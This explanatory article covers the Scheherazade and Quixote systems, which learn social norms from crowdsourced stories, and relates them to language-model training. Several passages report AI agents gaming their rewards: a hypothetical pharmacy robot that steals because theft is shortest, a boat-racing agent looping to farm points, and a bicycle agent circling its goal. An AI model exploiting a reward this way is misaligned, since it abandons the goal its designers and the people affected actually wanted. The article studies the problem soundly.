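# Learning values from stories: Scheherazade, Quixote and what language-model training kept from them

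## Why researchers turned to stories to teach machines how to behave

Learning values from stories is an approach in artificial intelligence in which a machine learns a society's norms of conduct from stories, so programmers don't have to write the norms as rules. A group at Georgia Tech developed it during the 2010s and built two systems. Scheherazade learns from crowdsourced stories how a situation usually unfolds, and Quixote turns such stories into rewards for an artificial agent. Some developers now use a related method, training language models on stories in which an AI behaves well.

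The group's standard example is a robot that has to fill a prescription for someone too ill to leave the house. In Everwas' *How to train a robot to be nice* (2016), a post on a personal blog, the robot earns a large reward for getting the medicine and loses a little for every action it performs. If the medicine is worth 100 points and each action loses one point, buying it in 30 actions scores 70, while robbing the pharmacy in 10 actions scores 90. Harrison and Riedl (2016), in *Towards Learning From Stories*, expected the same of a simulated agent rewarded only for retrieving the drugs. It would be inclined to steal them, because theft takes the fewest actions. The reward doesn't account for the pharmacist, so the robot could steal without malfunctioning. Mark Riedl, who led the work, drew the general lesson in a comment quoted in a forum post, *[Link] Using Stories to Teach Human Values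 to Artificial Agents*: "the standard metrics for success (eg, efficiency) are not socially best."

The agent in this example learns by reinforcement, or trial and error guided by a reward, which is a number it receives after each action. Each action takes it from one state (where it stands, what it carries, whether it has a prescription) to another, sometimes with an element of chance. It learns a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each state, and the best policy collects the most reward over time. The agent discounts later rewards, multiplying a reward n steps ahead by γ to the power n, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.9, a reward of 100 is worth about 35 when it is ten steps ahead and about 12 when it is twenty, so the agent favors the shorter route even when actions carry no penalty. Harrison and Riedl used Q-learning, a standard method in which the agent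 keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the discounted reward it can expect after taking action a in state s. After each action, it moves that estimate toward the reward it just received plus γ times its estimate for the best next action. Over many thousands of attempts, the estimates for earlier steps come to reflect the reward at the end of the errand. The agent acts mostly at random at first and later settles on the actions with the highest estimates.

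An agent that loses points only for stealing still has a reason to push past the people waiting in line, and a programmer who adds a penalty for pushing must then think of the next shortcut before the agent finds it. Riedl (2016), in *Computational Narrative Intelligence*, called it "intractable" to encode a comprehensive set of values or rewards by hand for any domain as complex as the real world. He also found broader rules insufficient. In a workshop talk summarized in the National Academies' *Use of Machine Learning for Privacy Ethics*, he argued that the three laws of robotics from Isaac Asimov's fiction forbid a robot to harm people without clearly defining harm, which could be physical, psychological or both. He also thought it nearly impossible to guarantee that a robot never harms anyone, even by accident. He considered a weaker goal reasonable, which was to build systems that share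 people's values and act in line with them.

The argument for using stories is about scale. In a simulated errand with a few buildings and a short list of possible actions, a programmer could well write the missing penalties in an afternoon. The group's simulations can therefore show that stories can replace hand-written penalties, but not that stories are necessary.

### Scripts and the cost of writing them

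People get by without a complete list of norms. According to an essay in HuffPost, a "socially and culturally agreed-upon script" keeps hungry people in a restaurant from running into the kitchen and grabbing food. Roger Schank and Robert Abelson introduced scripts in a 1977 book as a form of knowledge that a computer would need to understand stories. A script contains the typical events of a familiar situation, in their usual temporal and causal order. Their best-known example is eating in a restaurant, where a customer comes in, sits down, orders, eats, pays and leaves. Someone who knows the script can fill in what a story omits. If they hear that a man ordered soup and later left a tip, they assume that the soup arrived and that he ate it.

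The alternative to scripts was planning, in which a program is given only individual actions, each with its preconditions and effects, and combines them in any order that is causally possible. Li (2015), in *Learning Knowledge to Support Domain-Independent Narrative Intelligence*, the doctoral thesis behind Scheherazade, gave two reasons why planning is not enough. One is speed. Even buying medicine involves a fair amount of reasoning. The pharmacist checks whether the customer has the necessary prescription, and the customer asks for a receipt in case the medicine has to be returned. A program could work this out from first principles every time, but following a known routine is faster.

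Li's other reason bears more directly on norms. Some conventions cannot be worked out from present circumstances. Whether people greet each other with a handshake or a bow may go back to historical conditions, such as hygiene, that have since disappeared, so a machine may never arrive at the right greeting unless it knows the custom. The argument fits greetings better than theft, since anyone can work out why stealing from a pharmacy is wrong. But that reasoning starts from the pharmacist's interests, which a reward for bringing home medicine omits.

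Scripts took a lot of labor because experts had to write them one situation at a time. Li described the resulting systems as working well in a few "micro-worlds" but losing their competence as soon as the subject changed. Riedl likewise attributed the narrowness of earlier story systems to a knowledge-engineering bottleneck. Researchers at Georgia Tech instead collected a small number of example stories, simple accounts of how a given situation unfolds, from people who knew the situation but needed no training in computer science. Scheherazade then combines the stories into a plot graph, a map of the situation's events and the order in which they can occur. Quixote later used such stories as examples of the behavior an agent should learn.

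Existing books and newspapers would have been cheaper still, but Riedl saw a problem with them, because people tell stories about what is unusual. A news report on a bank robbery covers what made that robbery newsworthy and skips what all bank robberies have in common, because the reader already knows it. A machine that learned only from such reports would miss the ordinary course of events, which a script is supposed to contain. The researchers paid people to write down typical stories so that the ordinary parts would be included.

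People can also teach machines good behavior by demonstrating a task. A method called inverse reinforcement learning then tries to recover the reward function that best explains the demonstrations. Or a person can watch an agent learn and praise or blame what it does. Harrison and Riedl (2016), in *Learning From Stories*, objected that demonstrations usually have to be complete runs through the agent's own environment, so the demonstrator must know how that environment works. Harrison, Banerjee and Riedl, in *Learning from Stories*, a workshop paper from the same year, added that physical demonstrations can be hard for elderly people and people with disabilities. Almost anyone can tell a story, and, as Riedl noted, a story can also include what a character is thinking, which an observer can't see. But storytellers skip steps that seem obvious and mention events that the agent has no means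 of carrying out, and much of the engineering in both systems deals with these problems.

### People, funding and dates

Scheherazade was originally meant for building training simulations, not for teaching norms to robots. Riedl came to Georgia Tech in 2007 and directed its Entertainment Intelligence Lab, where he worked on story generation and computer games. In 2011 he received a Young Faculty Award from DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. According to DARPA's *Choose Your Own Sociocultural Training Adventure* (2013), the agency was interested in cultural training for soldiers who deal with local populations abroad. Training simulations took a lot of time, money and skilled labor to build, and Scheherazade was intended to assemble them from the stories of people who had been in the situation. The early test cases were more everyday, such as going to a restaurant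 and catching an airplane. Li also had civilian uses in mind, such as preparing someone for a job interview in Japan or helping children with autism follow social conventions.

The first papers on the method date from 2012. Riedl's *Complete C.V.* lists several from that year, written with Boyang Li, then his doctoral student, and with Stephen Lee-Urban and D. Scott Appling, including "Learning sociocultural knowledge via crowdsourced examples." A conference paper on generating stories from plot graphs followed in July 2013. Li's committee approved his thesis on November 14, 2014, though its title page is dated May 2015. Brent Harrison joined the lab as a postdoctoral fellow that autumn and became Riedl's main collaborator on Quixote.

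Harrison and Riedl introduced Quixote in two workshop papers in February 2016 at the AAAI conference in Phoenix, one of the field's main meetings. *Towards Learning From Stories* is mostly about making it easier for non-experts to train an agent, and mentions sociocultural values only in its closing lines, as a possible future use. *Using Stories to Teach Human Values to Artificial Agents* (2016), written for a workshop on AI and ethics, is entirely about values. Georgia Tech's press release of the same title (2016) also focused on values. It began with public fears of unethical robots and presented stories as a substitute for the missing "user manual" for being human, but in it Riedl described the technique as a primitive first step, best suited to robots with a limited purpose. Two more papers came out in 2016, one with Siddhartha Banerjee that extended the pharmacy experiments and one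 about a simulated bank robbery.

DARPA and the Office of Naval Research (ONR), which funds science for the US Navy, paid for this work. In ONR's *Story Time* (2016), program manager Marc Steinberg said the navy was interested in how to explain complex concepts such as policies, values or ethics to robots.

Riedl's conference and workshop papers from 2017 and early 2018 deal with games and with generating stories by neural network, and none has a title about values. He continued to speak about the subject, including at an August 10, 2017 workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Challenges in Machine Generation of Analytic Products from Multi-Source Data* (2017). In that talk, where he also discussed Asimov's laws, he conceded that hand-picked collections of stories were themselves a bottleneck. Learning human conventions from the stories already on the internet would take deep learning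 (training neural networks with many layers), and researchers did not yet know how to do it. *Learning Norms from Stories* (2019) returned to the subject in print, using data from *Goofus & Gallant*, a long-running children's comic that contrasts a rude boy with a polite one.

### From story systems to language models

Language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, do learn from the stories on the internet, along with nearly everything else there. In pretraining, the model processes an enormous body of text and adjusts its internal numbers to predict each next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The resulting base model can continue almost any text and will write the thief's part as readily as the patient customer's. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen set of texts, such as conversations in which an assistant gives good answers, and makes similar behavior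 more likely. In the reinforcement-learning stage, the model produces answers and receives a reward for each, either from an automatic check or from a second model that predicts which answers people would prefer. In the terms of the pharmacy example, the text so far is the state, the next token is the action, and the model is the policy. According to the online book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, developers who train on people's preferences concentrate on performance at specific skills and do less to measure how well a model matches specific values.

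Both kinds of system can learn from stories and from rewards, but they connect the two differently. In Quixote, the stories determine the reward, and the agent learns from the text only through that reward. A language model learns directly from the text, and its rewards usually come from somewhere else. How much we can learn about language models from the older systems is therefore unclear. It depends on what Scheherazade and Quixote showed in the small worlds where the group tested them, and on which of their assumptions language-model training has kept. The most important of these assumptions is probably that a learner given stories about good behavior will imitate the well-behaved character.

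## Scheherazade: learning from crowdsourced stories how a situation usually unfolds

Li and his colleagues built Scheherazade to generate stories. From a few dozen short accounts of one situation, such as a bank robbery, the program learns a plot graph and uses it to produce new accounts. Social norms mattered because readers notice when a character ignores them. *Automatically Learning to Tell Stories about Social Situations from the Crowd*, by Li, Lee-Urban and colleagues, gives the example of a love story in which a boy takes a girl to the movies. To make the story believable, a program should know when he can hold her hand and when he can try to kiss her. The group also hoped that virtual characters and robots would use such knowledge to act in social situations, but at this stage it built only programs for telling and playing stories. Quixote, which uses stories to train an agent's behavior,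 came later.

### Collecting the stories

The stories came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Workers received a short description of a situation and wrote 10 to 20 sentences covering it from beginning to end. Li paid between $0.60 and $1 for each story he accepted.

Free prose was too hard for the language software of the time, so workers had to follow rules that kept their writing simple. Each sentence had to describe a single activity with a single verb. Workers had to use the characters' names, such as John for the robber and Sally for the bank teller, instead of pronouns, so that the program didn't have to work out who "he" was. They also had to write in the past tense, because the software sometimes misidentified present-tense verbs such as "purchase" as nouns. Li corrected small slips by hand and rejected stories that broke too many of the rules.

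The stories also had to be ordinary. In an early attempt to collect stories about a movie date, one worker added a friend of John's who insisted on sitting with the couple and disrupted their evening. Li then changed the instructions to ask explicitly for typical or mundane stories, because a program that relies on statistics can't easily tell a creative story from a nonsensical one.

He collected stories about nine situations, ranging from 30 stories about a fast-food restaurant to 79 about a wife catching her husband in an affair. The bank-robbery corpus, which the group used repeatedly, has 60 stories averaging just under 12 sentences each. In one of them, John pulls out a gun, Sally starts to cry, and the police take him away before he gets any money. In another, he hands Sally a note, she fills a bag and triggers a silent alarm, and he thanks her and leaves.

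Li estimated that 60 to 80 stories are enough for a situation with 40 to 50 events, so a plot graph would cost roughly $36 to $80. For comparison, *Crowdsourcing Narrative Intelligence* (Li, Lee-Urban and colleagues, 2012) cites a simple hand-written model of restaurant behavior with 87 rules and a simulation game about a school prom with more than 5,000.

### From sentences to plot events

Scheherazade starts without a list of possible actions, so it groups similar sentences into plot events. For example, "John showed Sally a gun" and "John pulled out his gun" may describe the same event. A parser first breaks each sentence into grammatical relations, such as a verb and its subject or a verb and its object. The program then uses WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning, to compare the words that fill the same roles in two sentences. Words closer to the main verb count for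 more. The program also compares how far into the story each sentence comes, which helps to separate similar events, such as waiting in line for movie tickets and waiting in line for popcorn.

A clustering method called OPTICS then finds dense groups of similar sentences and leaves out isolated ones as noise. This assumes that if many people mention something, it belongs to the situation. In the robbery corpus, about 23% of the sentences belonged to no shared event.

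To test this step, Li sorted the sentences in each corpus by hand and compared the program's clusters with his own. He measured precision, which falls when the program puts sentences about different events together, and recall, which falls when it separates sentences about the same event. For the robbery stories, precision was 0.85 and recall was 0.59. Across the nine situations, precision ranged from 0.63 for making coffee to 0.91 for the movie date, and recall ranged from 0.36 to 0.69. Coffee making and wedding proposals had the lowest precision, probably because their corpora were small and over 40% of the sentences were noise.

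Mistakes at this stage carry over into the later steps. The movie-date graphs that Li evaluated therefore start from the clusters he had sorted by hand. Li assumed that a second round of crowdsourcing could clean up the program's own clusters almost as well. In a preliminary trial with the robbery stories, such a round raised purity, the share of sentences that match the main event of their cluster, from about 72% to 90%. The ordering results below show how well that step works on clean events, but are weaker evidence of what the system would achieve without human help.

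### Learning which event comes first

To decide whether event A comes before event B, the program looks at the stories that contain both and counts how many put A first. If n stories contain both events and k of them put A first, Li's measure of confidence is:

confidence = [C(n, 1) + C(n, 2) + … + C(n, k − 1)] / 2ⁿ

C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i stories out of n. The result is close to the probability that a fair coin, tossed n times, comes up heads fewer than k times. The sum omits the case of no heads, which makes little difference unless n is very small. If the order of the two events didn't matter, each story would be like a coin toss, so a high value means that chance alone would rarely put A first in so many stories.

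Five invented stories about buying medicine show how the decision works:

| Story | Plot events in the order told |
|---|---|
| 1 | John enters the pharmacy, waits in line, shows the prescription, pays cash, leaves |
| 2 | John enters the pharmacy, waits in line, shows the prescription, swipes a card, leaves |
| 3 | John waits in line, shows the prescription, pays cash, takes his change, leaves |
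| 4 | John enters the pharmacy, shows the prescription, waits in line, swipes a card, leaves |
| 5 | John enters the pharmacy, waits in line, shows the prescription, pays cash, leaves |

All five stories mention both waiting in line and showing the prescription, and four put the waiting first. With n = 5 and k = 4, the confidence is (5 + 10 + 10) / 32, or about 0.78. At a threshold of 0.75, the program accepts that waiting comes before showing the prescription, even though in story 4 John shows the prescription first and then lines up to pay. If one more writer had reversed the order, the confidence would have been 15/32, or about 0.47, and the program would have rejected that order. It would also have rejected the opposite order, which would have scored 5/32, so the graph would have left the two events unordered.

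With few stories, the program can miss an ordering even when the writers agree. In both stories where John swipes a card, he shows the prescription first, but with n = 2 and k = 2 the confidence is only 0.5. The program rejects the ordering, so a story generated from this graph could have John pay before he shows his prescription.

Li used a threshold of 0.75 for the robbery graph and added a repair step to recover some of the orderings that a high threshold discards. The program compares the distance between two events in the graph with their average distance in the stories. If two events are usually four sentences apart in the stories but only one step apart in the graph, a link is probably missing. The program then tries links it had rejected and keeps those that bring the two distances closer to each other without creating a loop. According to Li and colleagues, this reduced the mismatch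 by an average of 21% for the fast-food restaurant and 7.5% for the movie date.

Loops are a problem because a graph in which A precedes B, B precedes C and C precedes A has no possible first event. Li's later method prevents them by giving each event a whole-number level and accepting only links that run from a lower level to a higher one. Each accepted link adds log(confidence) − log(threshold) to a total, and a solver looks for the set of links with the highest total. This method typically uses a threshold of 0.5, so it keeps more links than the first method. Its stories are more linear and contain fewer mistakes, but the first method's graphs allow more variety.

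Li tested both methods on the movie date with 144 Mechanical Turk workers. They judged 30 pairs of events that were adjacent in the threshold method's graph and 29 pairs that the method had left unordered. For each pair, a worker chose which event was more likely to come first or answered that it was impossible to tell. Each worker saw seven pairs, including two with obvious answers to check that the worker was paying attention.

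The workers agreed with the threshold method 53% of the time and with the optimization method 57% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. On the 29% of pairs where the workers were unanimous, agreement rose to 76% and 88%. It is safer to rely on a link in one of these graphs than to conclude anything from a missing link. When all the workers agreed on the order of two linked events, the graphs always showed the same order. When the graphs left two events unordered, workers agreed only about a third of the time or less. The question may partly explain this, because a worker can find one order more likely and still consider both possible.

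### Alternatives and optional events

A customer pays by cash or card, and a robber escapes or gets caught. If the graph contained only orderings, a generated story could include both outcomes. The program therefore looks for events that exclude each other, using mutual information, which measures how much the presence or absence of one event reveals about another:

MI = Σ p(a, b) × log [p(a, b) / (p(a) × p(b))]

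The sum covers four cases, since a story can contain both events, only the first, only the second, or neither. Mutual information is also high for two events that always occur together, so Li added a second condition: the two cases in which only one event occurs must together contribute a positive amount. In the invented pharmacy stories, three customers pay cash, two swipe a card, and nobody does both. The mutual information is about 0.67 with natural logarithms, and all of it comes from the cases in which only one event occurs. This is above the 0.05 threshold Li used for the robbery graph, so the program would treat cash and card as alternatives.

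Sometimes one event both precedes and excludes another. In the robbery graph that Guzdial, Harrison and colleagues (2015) turned into a game in *Crowdsourcing Open Interactive Narrative*, John covers his face before he reaches the teller, and Sally doesn't greet a man with a covered face. If every earlier event were required, John would always have to cover his face first, and Sally could never greet him. Scheherazade resolves such contradictions by making the earlier event optional and the later one conditional, so that the later event can happen only if the story has skipped the earlier one. The program doesn't do this if the story can still reach the later event by another route.

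### Generating new stories

The program generates a story by moving through the graph one event at a time. An event becomes available once all the events that must precede it have happened, except those that are optional or already deleted. After choosing an available event, the program deletes every event that it excludes. It also deletes any later event that these deletions leave without predecessors, and any optional event that the story has passed. It stops when it reaches an event with no successors.

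Purdy and Riedl later used plot graphs to infer what a story leaves unsaid. Their paper, *Reading Between the Lines* (2016), gives a small example with four events. Event 1 comes before events 2 and 3, which both come before event 4. The graph allows two stories, 1-2-3-4 and 1-3-2-4. If events 2 and 3 exclude each other, the two possible stories are instead 1-2-4 and 1-3-4.

*Toward Autonomous Crowd-Powered Creation of Interactive Narratives* (Li, Lee-Urban and Riedl, 2012) follows the same process through a bank robbery. John has entered the bank, seen Sally, waited in line and approached her. Five events can happen next: Sally greets John, Sally is scared, John gives her a bag, John hands her a note, or John pulls out a gun. If he pulls out the gun, the program deletes the note and several events that depend on it, such as Sally reading it. It also deletes the greeting, because it was optional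 and the story has moved past it.

This graph, learned from 60 stories, had 31 events and allowed at least 149,148 different sequences. The count depends heavily on the version of the graph. Purdy and Riedl reported more than 30 million sequences for a version with 34 events. That was too many to generate in full, so they removed six events, which left 127,116 sequences. Many of these presumably differ only in the order of minor events, so the totals are a poor measure of how many interestingly different robberies the program can produce.

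To find out whether the generated stories made sense, Li asked 450 Mechanical Turk workers to edit robbery stories until they were coherent. The workers could delete events, move them, or add up to three new ones. Some edited the 60 original stories, others 100 stories that Scheherazade had generated, and the rest 30 random sequences of events from the graph. Three people edited each generated or random story. Li inserted one obviously wrong event into every story and discarded the answers of anyone who failed to delete it.

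| Average per story | Written by workers | Generated from the graph | Random sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original length in events | 12.78 | 23.14 | 23.00 |
| Events added | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.80 |
| Events deleted | 0.30 | 0.76 | 2.29 |
| Events moved | 0.57 | 4.88 | 14.67 |
| Events moved, relative to length | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.64 |

The generated stories were almost twice as long as the originals because the graph combines events from many writers, each of whom had left some out. They were about as complete as the originals, with no significant difference in the number of events editors added. Editors deleted more events from the generated stories, but this difference disappeared without two events that were rare in the corpus, waiting in line and opening the door, which accounted for nearly two-thirds of the deletions.

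The generated stories were weakest in the order of their events. Editors moved nearly five events in an average generated story and about half an event in an average story by a worker. Relative to story length, they still moved about five times as many events in the generated stories. About a third of the moves led to an order that the graph also allowed, so some may have been a matter of taste. The rest broke one of the graph's constraints, which suggests that some constraints were too strict.

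*Story Generation with Crowdsourced Plot Graphs*, the 2013 conference paper, describes the generated stories as comparable in quality to simple stories by untrained people. Li's figures support this claim for the choice of events but not for their order. The test measured only coherence, and the people who wrote the comparison stories had been told to write plainly and predictably.

### Playing the robber

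In the interactive version, a player plays one character, usually John, and chooses among the events that John can perform next. The program controls everyone else. If both John and another character can act, it waits five seconds for the player and then picks one of the other character's actions at random. Near the end of the robbery game, the police may arrive before John can drive away if the player is slow.

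Guzdial and colleagues tested this version with 120 players, 40 for each of three graphs. The first was the graph Scheherazade had learned. For the second, the lead author corrected the learned graph by hand until he could no longer improve it, and outside experts in interactive stories suggested further changes. The third had random links. All three graphs used the same events and differed only in the links between them. Each player played through a robbery and a movie date, then read a transcript of their own game and marked whatever was contradictory or made no sense.

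In the robbery game, players marked a median of 3 errors with either the learned or the corrected graph, and 12.5 with the random one. Their ratings of how well they understood the story, how much they enjoyed it and how active a role they could take did not differ significantly between the learned and corrected graphs.

The movie date went less well, with a median of 10 errors for the learned graph, 3 for the corrected one and 18.5 for the random one. Many of the errors came from the beginning, because some writers started their stories at Sally's home and others at the theater. The program had too few examples of either opening to order the events properly, so a player could meet Sally at the theater and then have to drive to her house. When the researchers left out the first four events, the median for the learned graph fell to 5.

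The robbery result is impressive for a graph built from 60 short stories, but the comparison with human work is narrow. The human author could only rearrange events that the program had already found. The researchers also wrote the descriptions that players read, because the workers' simple sentences were dull to read. Guzdial and colleagues acknowledged that a person without these limits could write something more creative, and that writing interactive stories by hand was still the most cost-effective method.

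### What the graph leaves out

A plot graph contains the events that people mention and the order in which they mention them, but not the reasons for that order. Its links represent strict requirements and habits in the same way. People have to get a meal before they can eat it, but buying popcorn before finding a seat is only a custom. A person who knows this can drop the custom when the movie is about to start, but a program that has only the graph can't tell which constraints are safe to drop.

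Li considered learning causes from the stories but found that people omit the most obvious ones. Writers describing a restaurant tended to mention finding a table or sitting down, but not both, because one so clearly leads to the other. He used this pair in the instructions as an example of what not to leave out, but it had little effect.

The graph represents feelings only as events. "Sally is scared" has the same status as "John opens bank door," and nothing marks it as a reaction to the gun. In one story that Li and colleagues published, Sally reads the note, sees the gun, fills the bag, presses the alarm and hands over the money. Her fear is first mentioned after John has taken the bag.

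Motives are missing too. When Li wanted livelier text, he paid workers to write more detailed sentences for each event and encouraged them to describe the characters' intentions and facial expressions. The program used these sentences only to vary the wording. It could tell a story in a positive or negative tone by scoring the words in each sentence. For the event in which John draws his weapon, the positive version it selected was "John pulled out the gun, still smiling." Li pointed out that a smiling criminal may be even scarier than usual.

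The graph also contains no judgment of right or wrong. The researchers call a sequence of events "legal" if it breaks none of the graph's constraints, so the term covers every robbery the program generates. The story can end with John's arrest or with his escape. Li calculated how typical each event was of a robbery, with the median event scoring 1. The arrest scored 1.76 and driving away scored 1.28. The stories about an affair went through the same procedure as the stories about making coffee. The graph captures what people expect to happen in a situation, so whether a character who follows it behaves well depends on which situation the researchers chose. A character who followed a graph of ordinary pharmacy visits, for example, would pay for his medicine.

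## Quixote: turning stories into a reward signal

Harrison and Riedl built Quixote to train an agent that acts like such a character in a simulated world. The system arranges a set of cleaned stories in a trajectory tree, a branching structure in which every path from root to leaf is one acceptable sequence of plot events. Georgia Tech compared the tree to a Choose-Your-Own-Adventure novel. Quixote then matches the events to actions the agent can take and attaches a reward to each match, and the agent learns by trial and error.

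Harrison was the first author of three papers on the method in 2016, each describing a slightly different version of the system. The February version starts from a plot graph that Harrison and Riedl drew by hand, expands it into all the stories it allows, and assumes that every event in the graph exists in the agent's world. The version they developed with Banerjee takes a set of stories as input and handles events that match no action or several actions. The October version is the first of the three to run the whole process on crowdsourced stories, which it cleans with Scheherazade's method. It also matches events to actions before it builds the tree, so it can leave out events the agent cannot carry out.

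### Building the tree

The tree begins as a single root, which stands for the point before anything has happened. For each story, the program starts at the root and goes through the events in order. If the current node already has a child for the next event, the program moves to that child. If not, it adds one and moves there.

Suppose that cleaning has produced three short stories:

1. John enters the pharmacy, waits in line, shows the prescription, pays, goes home.
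2. John enters the pharmacy, waits in line, asks for a weaker medicine, pays, goes home.
3. John withdraws money, enters the pharmacy, waits in line, shows the prescription, pays, goes home.

Story 1 produces a chain of five nodes. Story 2 follows the first two and then starts a new branch. That branch needs its own nodes for paying and going home, because the program looks only at the children of the current node. Story 3 begins with a different event, so it shares nothing with the other two.

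```
Start
├── enters the pharmacy
│   └── waits in line
│       ├── shows the prescription
│       │   └── pays
│       │       └── goes home            (story 1)
│       └── asks for a weaker medicine
│           └── pays
│               └── goes home            (story 2)
└── withdraws money
    └── enters the pharmacy
        └── waits in line
            └── shows the prescription
                └── pays
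                    └── goes home        (story 3)
```

The tree has 14 nodes below the start but only seven different plot events. Paying appears three times because each node represents everything that has happened up to that point, and John can reach payment by three different routes.

### Why the agent's state includes its place in the tree

Q-learning assumes the Markov property, which means that the current state contains everything relevant to what happens next, including the next reward. Stories often lack this property. A customer at the counter with money in hand is in the same state whether he waited his turn or pushed past everyone else, but he should earn a reward for paying only if he waited.

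Quixote solves this by including the agent's place in the tree in its state, which pairs the situation in the simulated world with the last node the agent reached. When the agent performs an action that matches one of that node's children, it receives a reward and moves to that child. Any other action leaves it at the same node. An agent that enters the pharmacy and goes straight to the counter is still at "enters the pharmacy," whose only child is waiting in line, so paying brings no reward.

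The tree also stops the agent from collecting the same reward repeatedly. Stories often mention actions that an agent can repeat, such as entering a building. Suppose that entering the pharmacy always earned 10 points and leaving lost 1. An agent could gain 9 points per round trip forever, while the five events of story 1, at 10 points each, are worth only 50. Discounting later rewards doesn't fix this. With a discount factor of 0.9, going in and out forever is worth about 48 points, and completing story 1 without a wasted action is worth about 41. With the tree, the agent has already moved past "enters the pharmacy" after its first entry, so entering again earns nothing.

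Agents do learn such tricks. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent playing a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in circles and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It scored on average 20% more than human players without finishing the race. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) recounts a similar experiment from 1998, in which an agent steering a bicycle was rewarded for moving closer to its goal and learned to circle the goal indefinitely. The paper also quotes a textbook in which Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto warn that an agent rewarded for subgoals might achieve them "without achieving the real goal."

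Quixote rewards subgoals on purpose. Sutton and Barto advise against this, which makes sense when a designer cares only about the result, but on a trip to the pharmacy the designer also wants the agent to wait and pay. Quixote can't use the usual safe way of adding rewards, because it has to change which policy is best. Ng, Harada and Russell, in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, showed how to add rewards that guide learning without changing the best policy. The designer gives each state a number, called its potential, and the agent gains or loses points as the potential rises or falls, so going in circles gains it nothing. But if the original reward makes theft the best policy, theft will still be the best policy after these rewards are added.

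*Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) describes a more general way to track an agent's progress. A reward machine has a few states of its own and moves between them when certain events happen. Its current state determines which rewards the agent can get next. If the agent has to bring coffee to an office, the machine needs only two states, one until the agent gets the coffee and one until it delivers it. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) explains the machine as just enough memory for standard learning algorithms to handle rewards that depend on the past.

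A trajectory tree provides the same kind of memory as a reward machine but uses more space. Different routes through a reward machine can lead to the same state, so it can merge tree nodes that have identical continuations. For the three stories above, a reward machine would need nine states, including the final one, while the tree has 15 nodes, including the start.

The agent has to learn what to do in each combination of world state and node, so the learning problem grows in proportion to the number of nodes. The tree for the first pharmacy simulation had 827 nodes, so the same situation could appear in hundreds of versions. The number of nodes can also rise very quickly. If five events can happen in any order, they form 120 stories and a tree with 325 nodes below the start, although there are only 32 combinations of events that have or haven't happened. Harrison and Riedl accepted the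 longer training time because the agent trains in advance and should need to do so only once per environment.

### Matching plot events to actions

The people who wrote the stories don't know what the agent can do, so Quixote needs a correspondence between plot events and the agent's actions. In the February version, the researchers matched these by hand. A few events corresponded to the outcome of an action rather than the action itself. For example, "get prescription" meant that a medical examination had succeeded.

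To find matches automatically, the program needs a short description of each action in ordinary language, which the researchers also had to supply. It converts the words into vectors, or lists of numbers, with word2vec, a method that gives similar vectors to words used in similar contexts. Adding up the vectors of the words in a sentence gives a vector for the whole sentence. In the October version, Harrison and Riedl calculated the similarity between a plot event and an action as:

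sim(E, A) = (1 / n_E) × Σ cos(e, A), summed over every sentence e in E

E is the plot event, n_E is the number of sentences in it, e is the vector of one of those sentences, and A is the vector of the action's label. The cosine, cos(e, A), is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The formula averages the similarity between the action's label and each sentence in the event. If an event contains three sentences whose cosines with a label are 0.82, 0.74 and 0.66, the similarity is 0.74.

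An action matches an event if their similarity is above a threshold. The researchers tried thresholds of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, so the action in this example would match at the first two but not the third. An event can match several actions, and vice versa. The version with Banerjee averages the word vectors in a sentence instead of adding them, but this doesn't affect the cosine, which depends only on the vectors' directions.

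This is a crude way to compare meanings. Adding word vectors ignores word order, so "John gave Sally the money" and "Sally gave John the money" have the same sum, although the difference matters in a story about a bank robbery. Words with opposite meanings can also have similar vectors, because people use them in similar contexts. In Harrison and Riedl's example, the plot event "Go To Bank" could match both going inside the bank and going outside it.

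Quixote removes events that don't match any action in the simulated world. This keeps the tree smaller, but it can also remove a norm. If the world has no action for waiting in line, that event disappears from all three pharmacy stories, and an agent that pushes to the front loses no reward. The agent can learn only the polite behavior that a programmer has built into its world, however well the stories describe the rest.

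### Assigning the rewards

The researchers used two reward rules. In the February version and the version with Banerjee, an action or state that advances the agent in the tree earns:

reward = 10 × the share of stories that contain the event

In the October version, the reward depends on how well the action matches the event:

reward = 2 × sim(E, A)

Under both rules, the agent loses 1 point for any action that doesn't advance it in the tree. Harrison and Riedl knew of no definitive method for setting reward values, because an agent's behavior depends heavily on its environment. They chose the base values of 10 and 2 because these worked in practice, and left finding such values automatically to future work.

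For the three invented stories, the first rule gives these rewards:

| Plot event | Stories that contain it | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Enters the pharmacy | 3 of 3 | 10 |
| Waits in line | 3 of 3 | 10 |
| Pays | 3 of 3 | 10 |
| Goes home | 3 of 3 | 10 |
| Shows the prescription | 2 of 3 | 6.7 |
| Withdraws money | 1 of 3 | 3.3 |
| Asks for a weaker medicine | 1 of 3 | 3.3 |

If each event takes one action and the agent doesn't discount later rewards, following story 1 earns 46.7 points. An agent that enters the pharmacy, grabs the medicine and runs home earns 10 points for entering, then loses 2, for a total of 8. Quixote has no special penalty for theft, so the agent loses 1 point for grabbing the medicine, the same as for a step across the room. Theft earns less because the agent stops advancing in the tree and misses all the later rewards, including the one for going home.

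Quixote's agent earns points for doing whatever its stories contain, which in stories about a bank robbery includes pulling out a gun. Georgia Tech says Quixote learns that it will be rewarded for acting like the protagonist and not the antagonist, but no step in the process identifies either of them.

Harrison and Riedl weighted events by how many stories contain them because they expected writers to include the important events more often. This is reasonable for an event such as buying the medicine. But Li had found that people tend to omit what seems too obvious to mention, so following a norm that everyone takes for granted could earn a small reward.

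The first rule also favors longer stories, because each additional event adds points. Story 3 is worth 50 points, more than story 1, although only one of the three writers mentioned withdrawing money. The extra 3.3 points are enough to offset a detour of up to three unrewarded steps, so an agent that already had enough money might still go to the bank if the bank was nearby.

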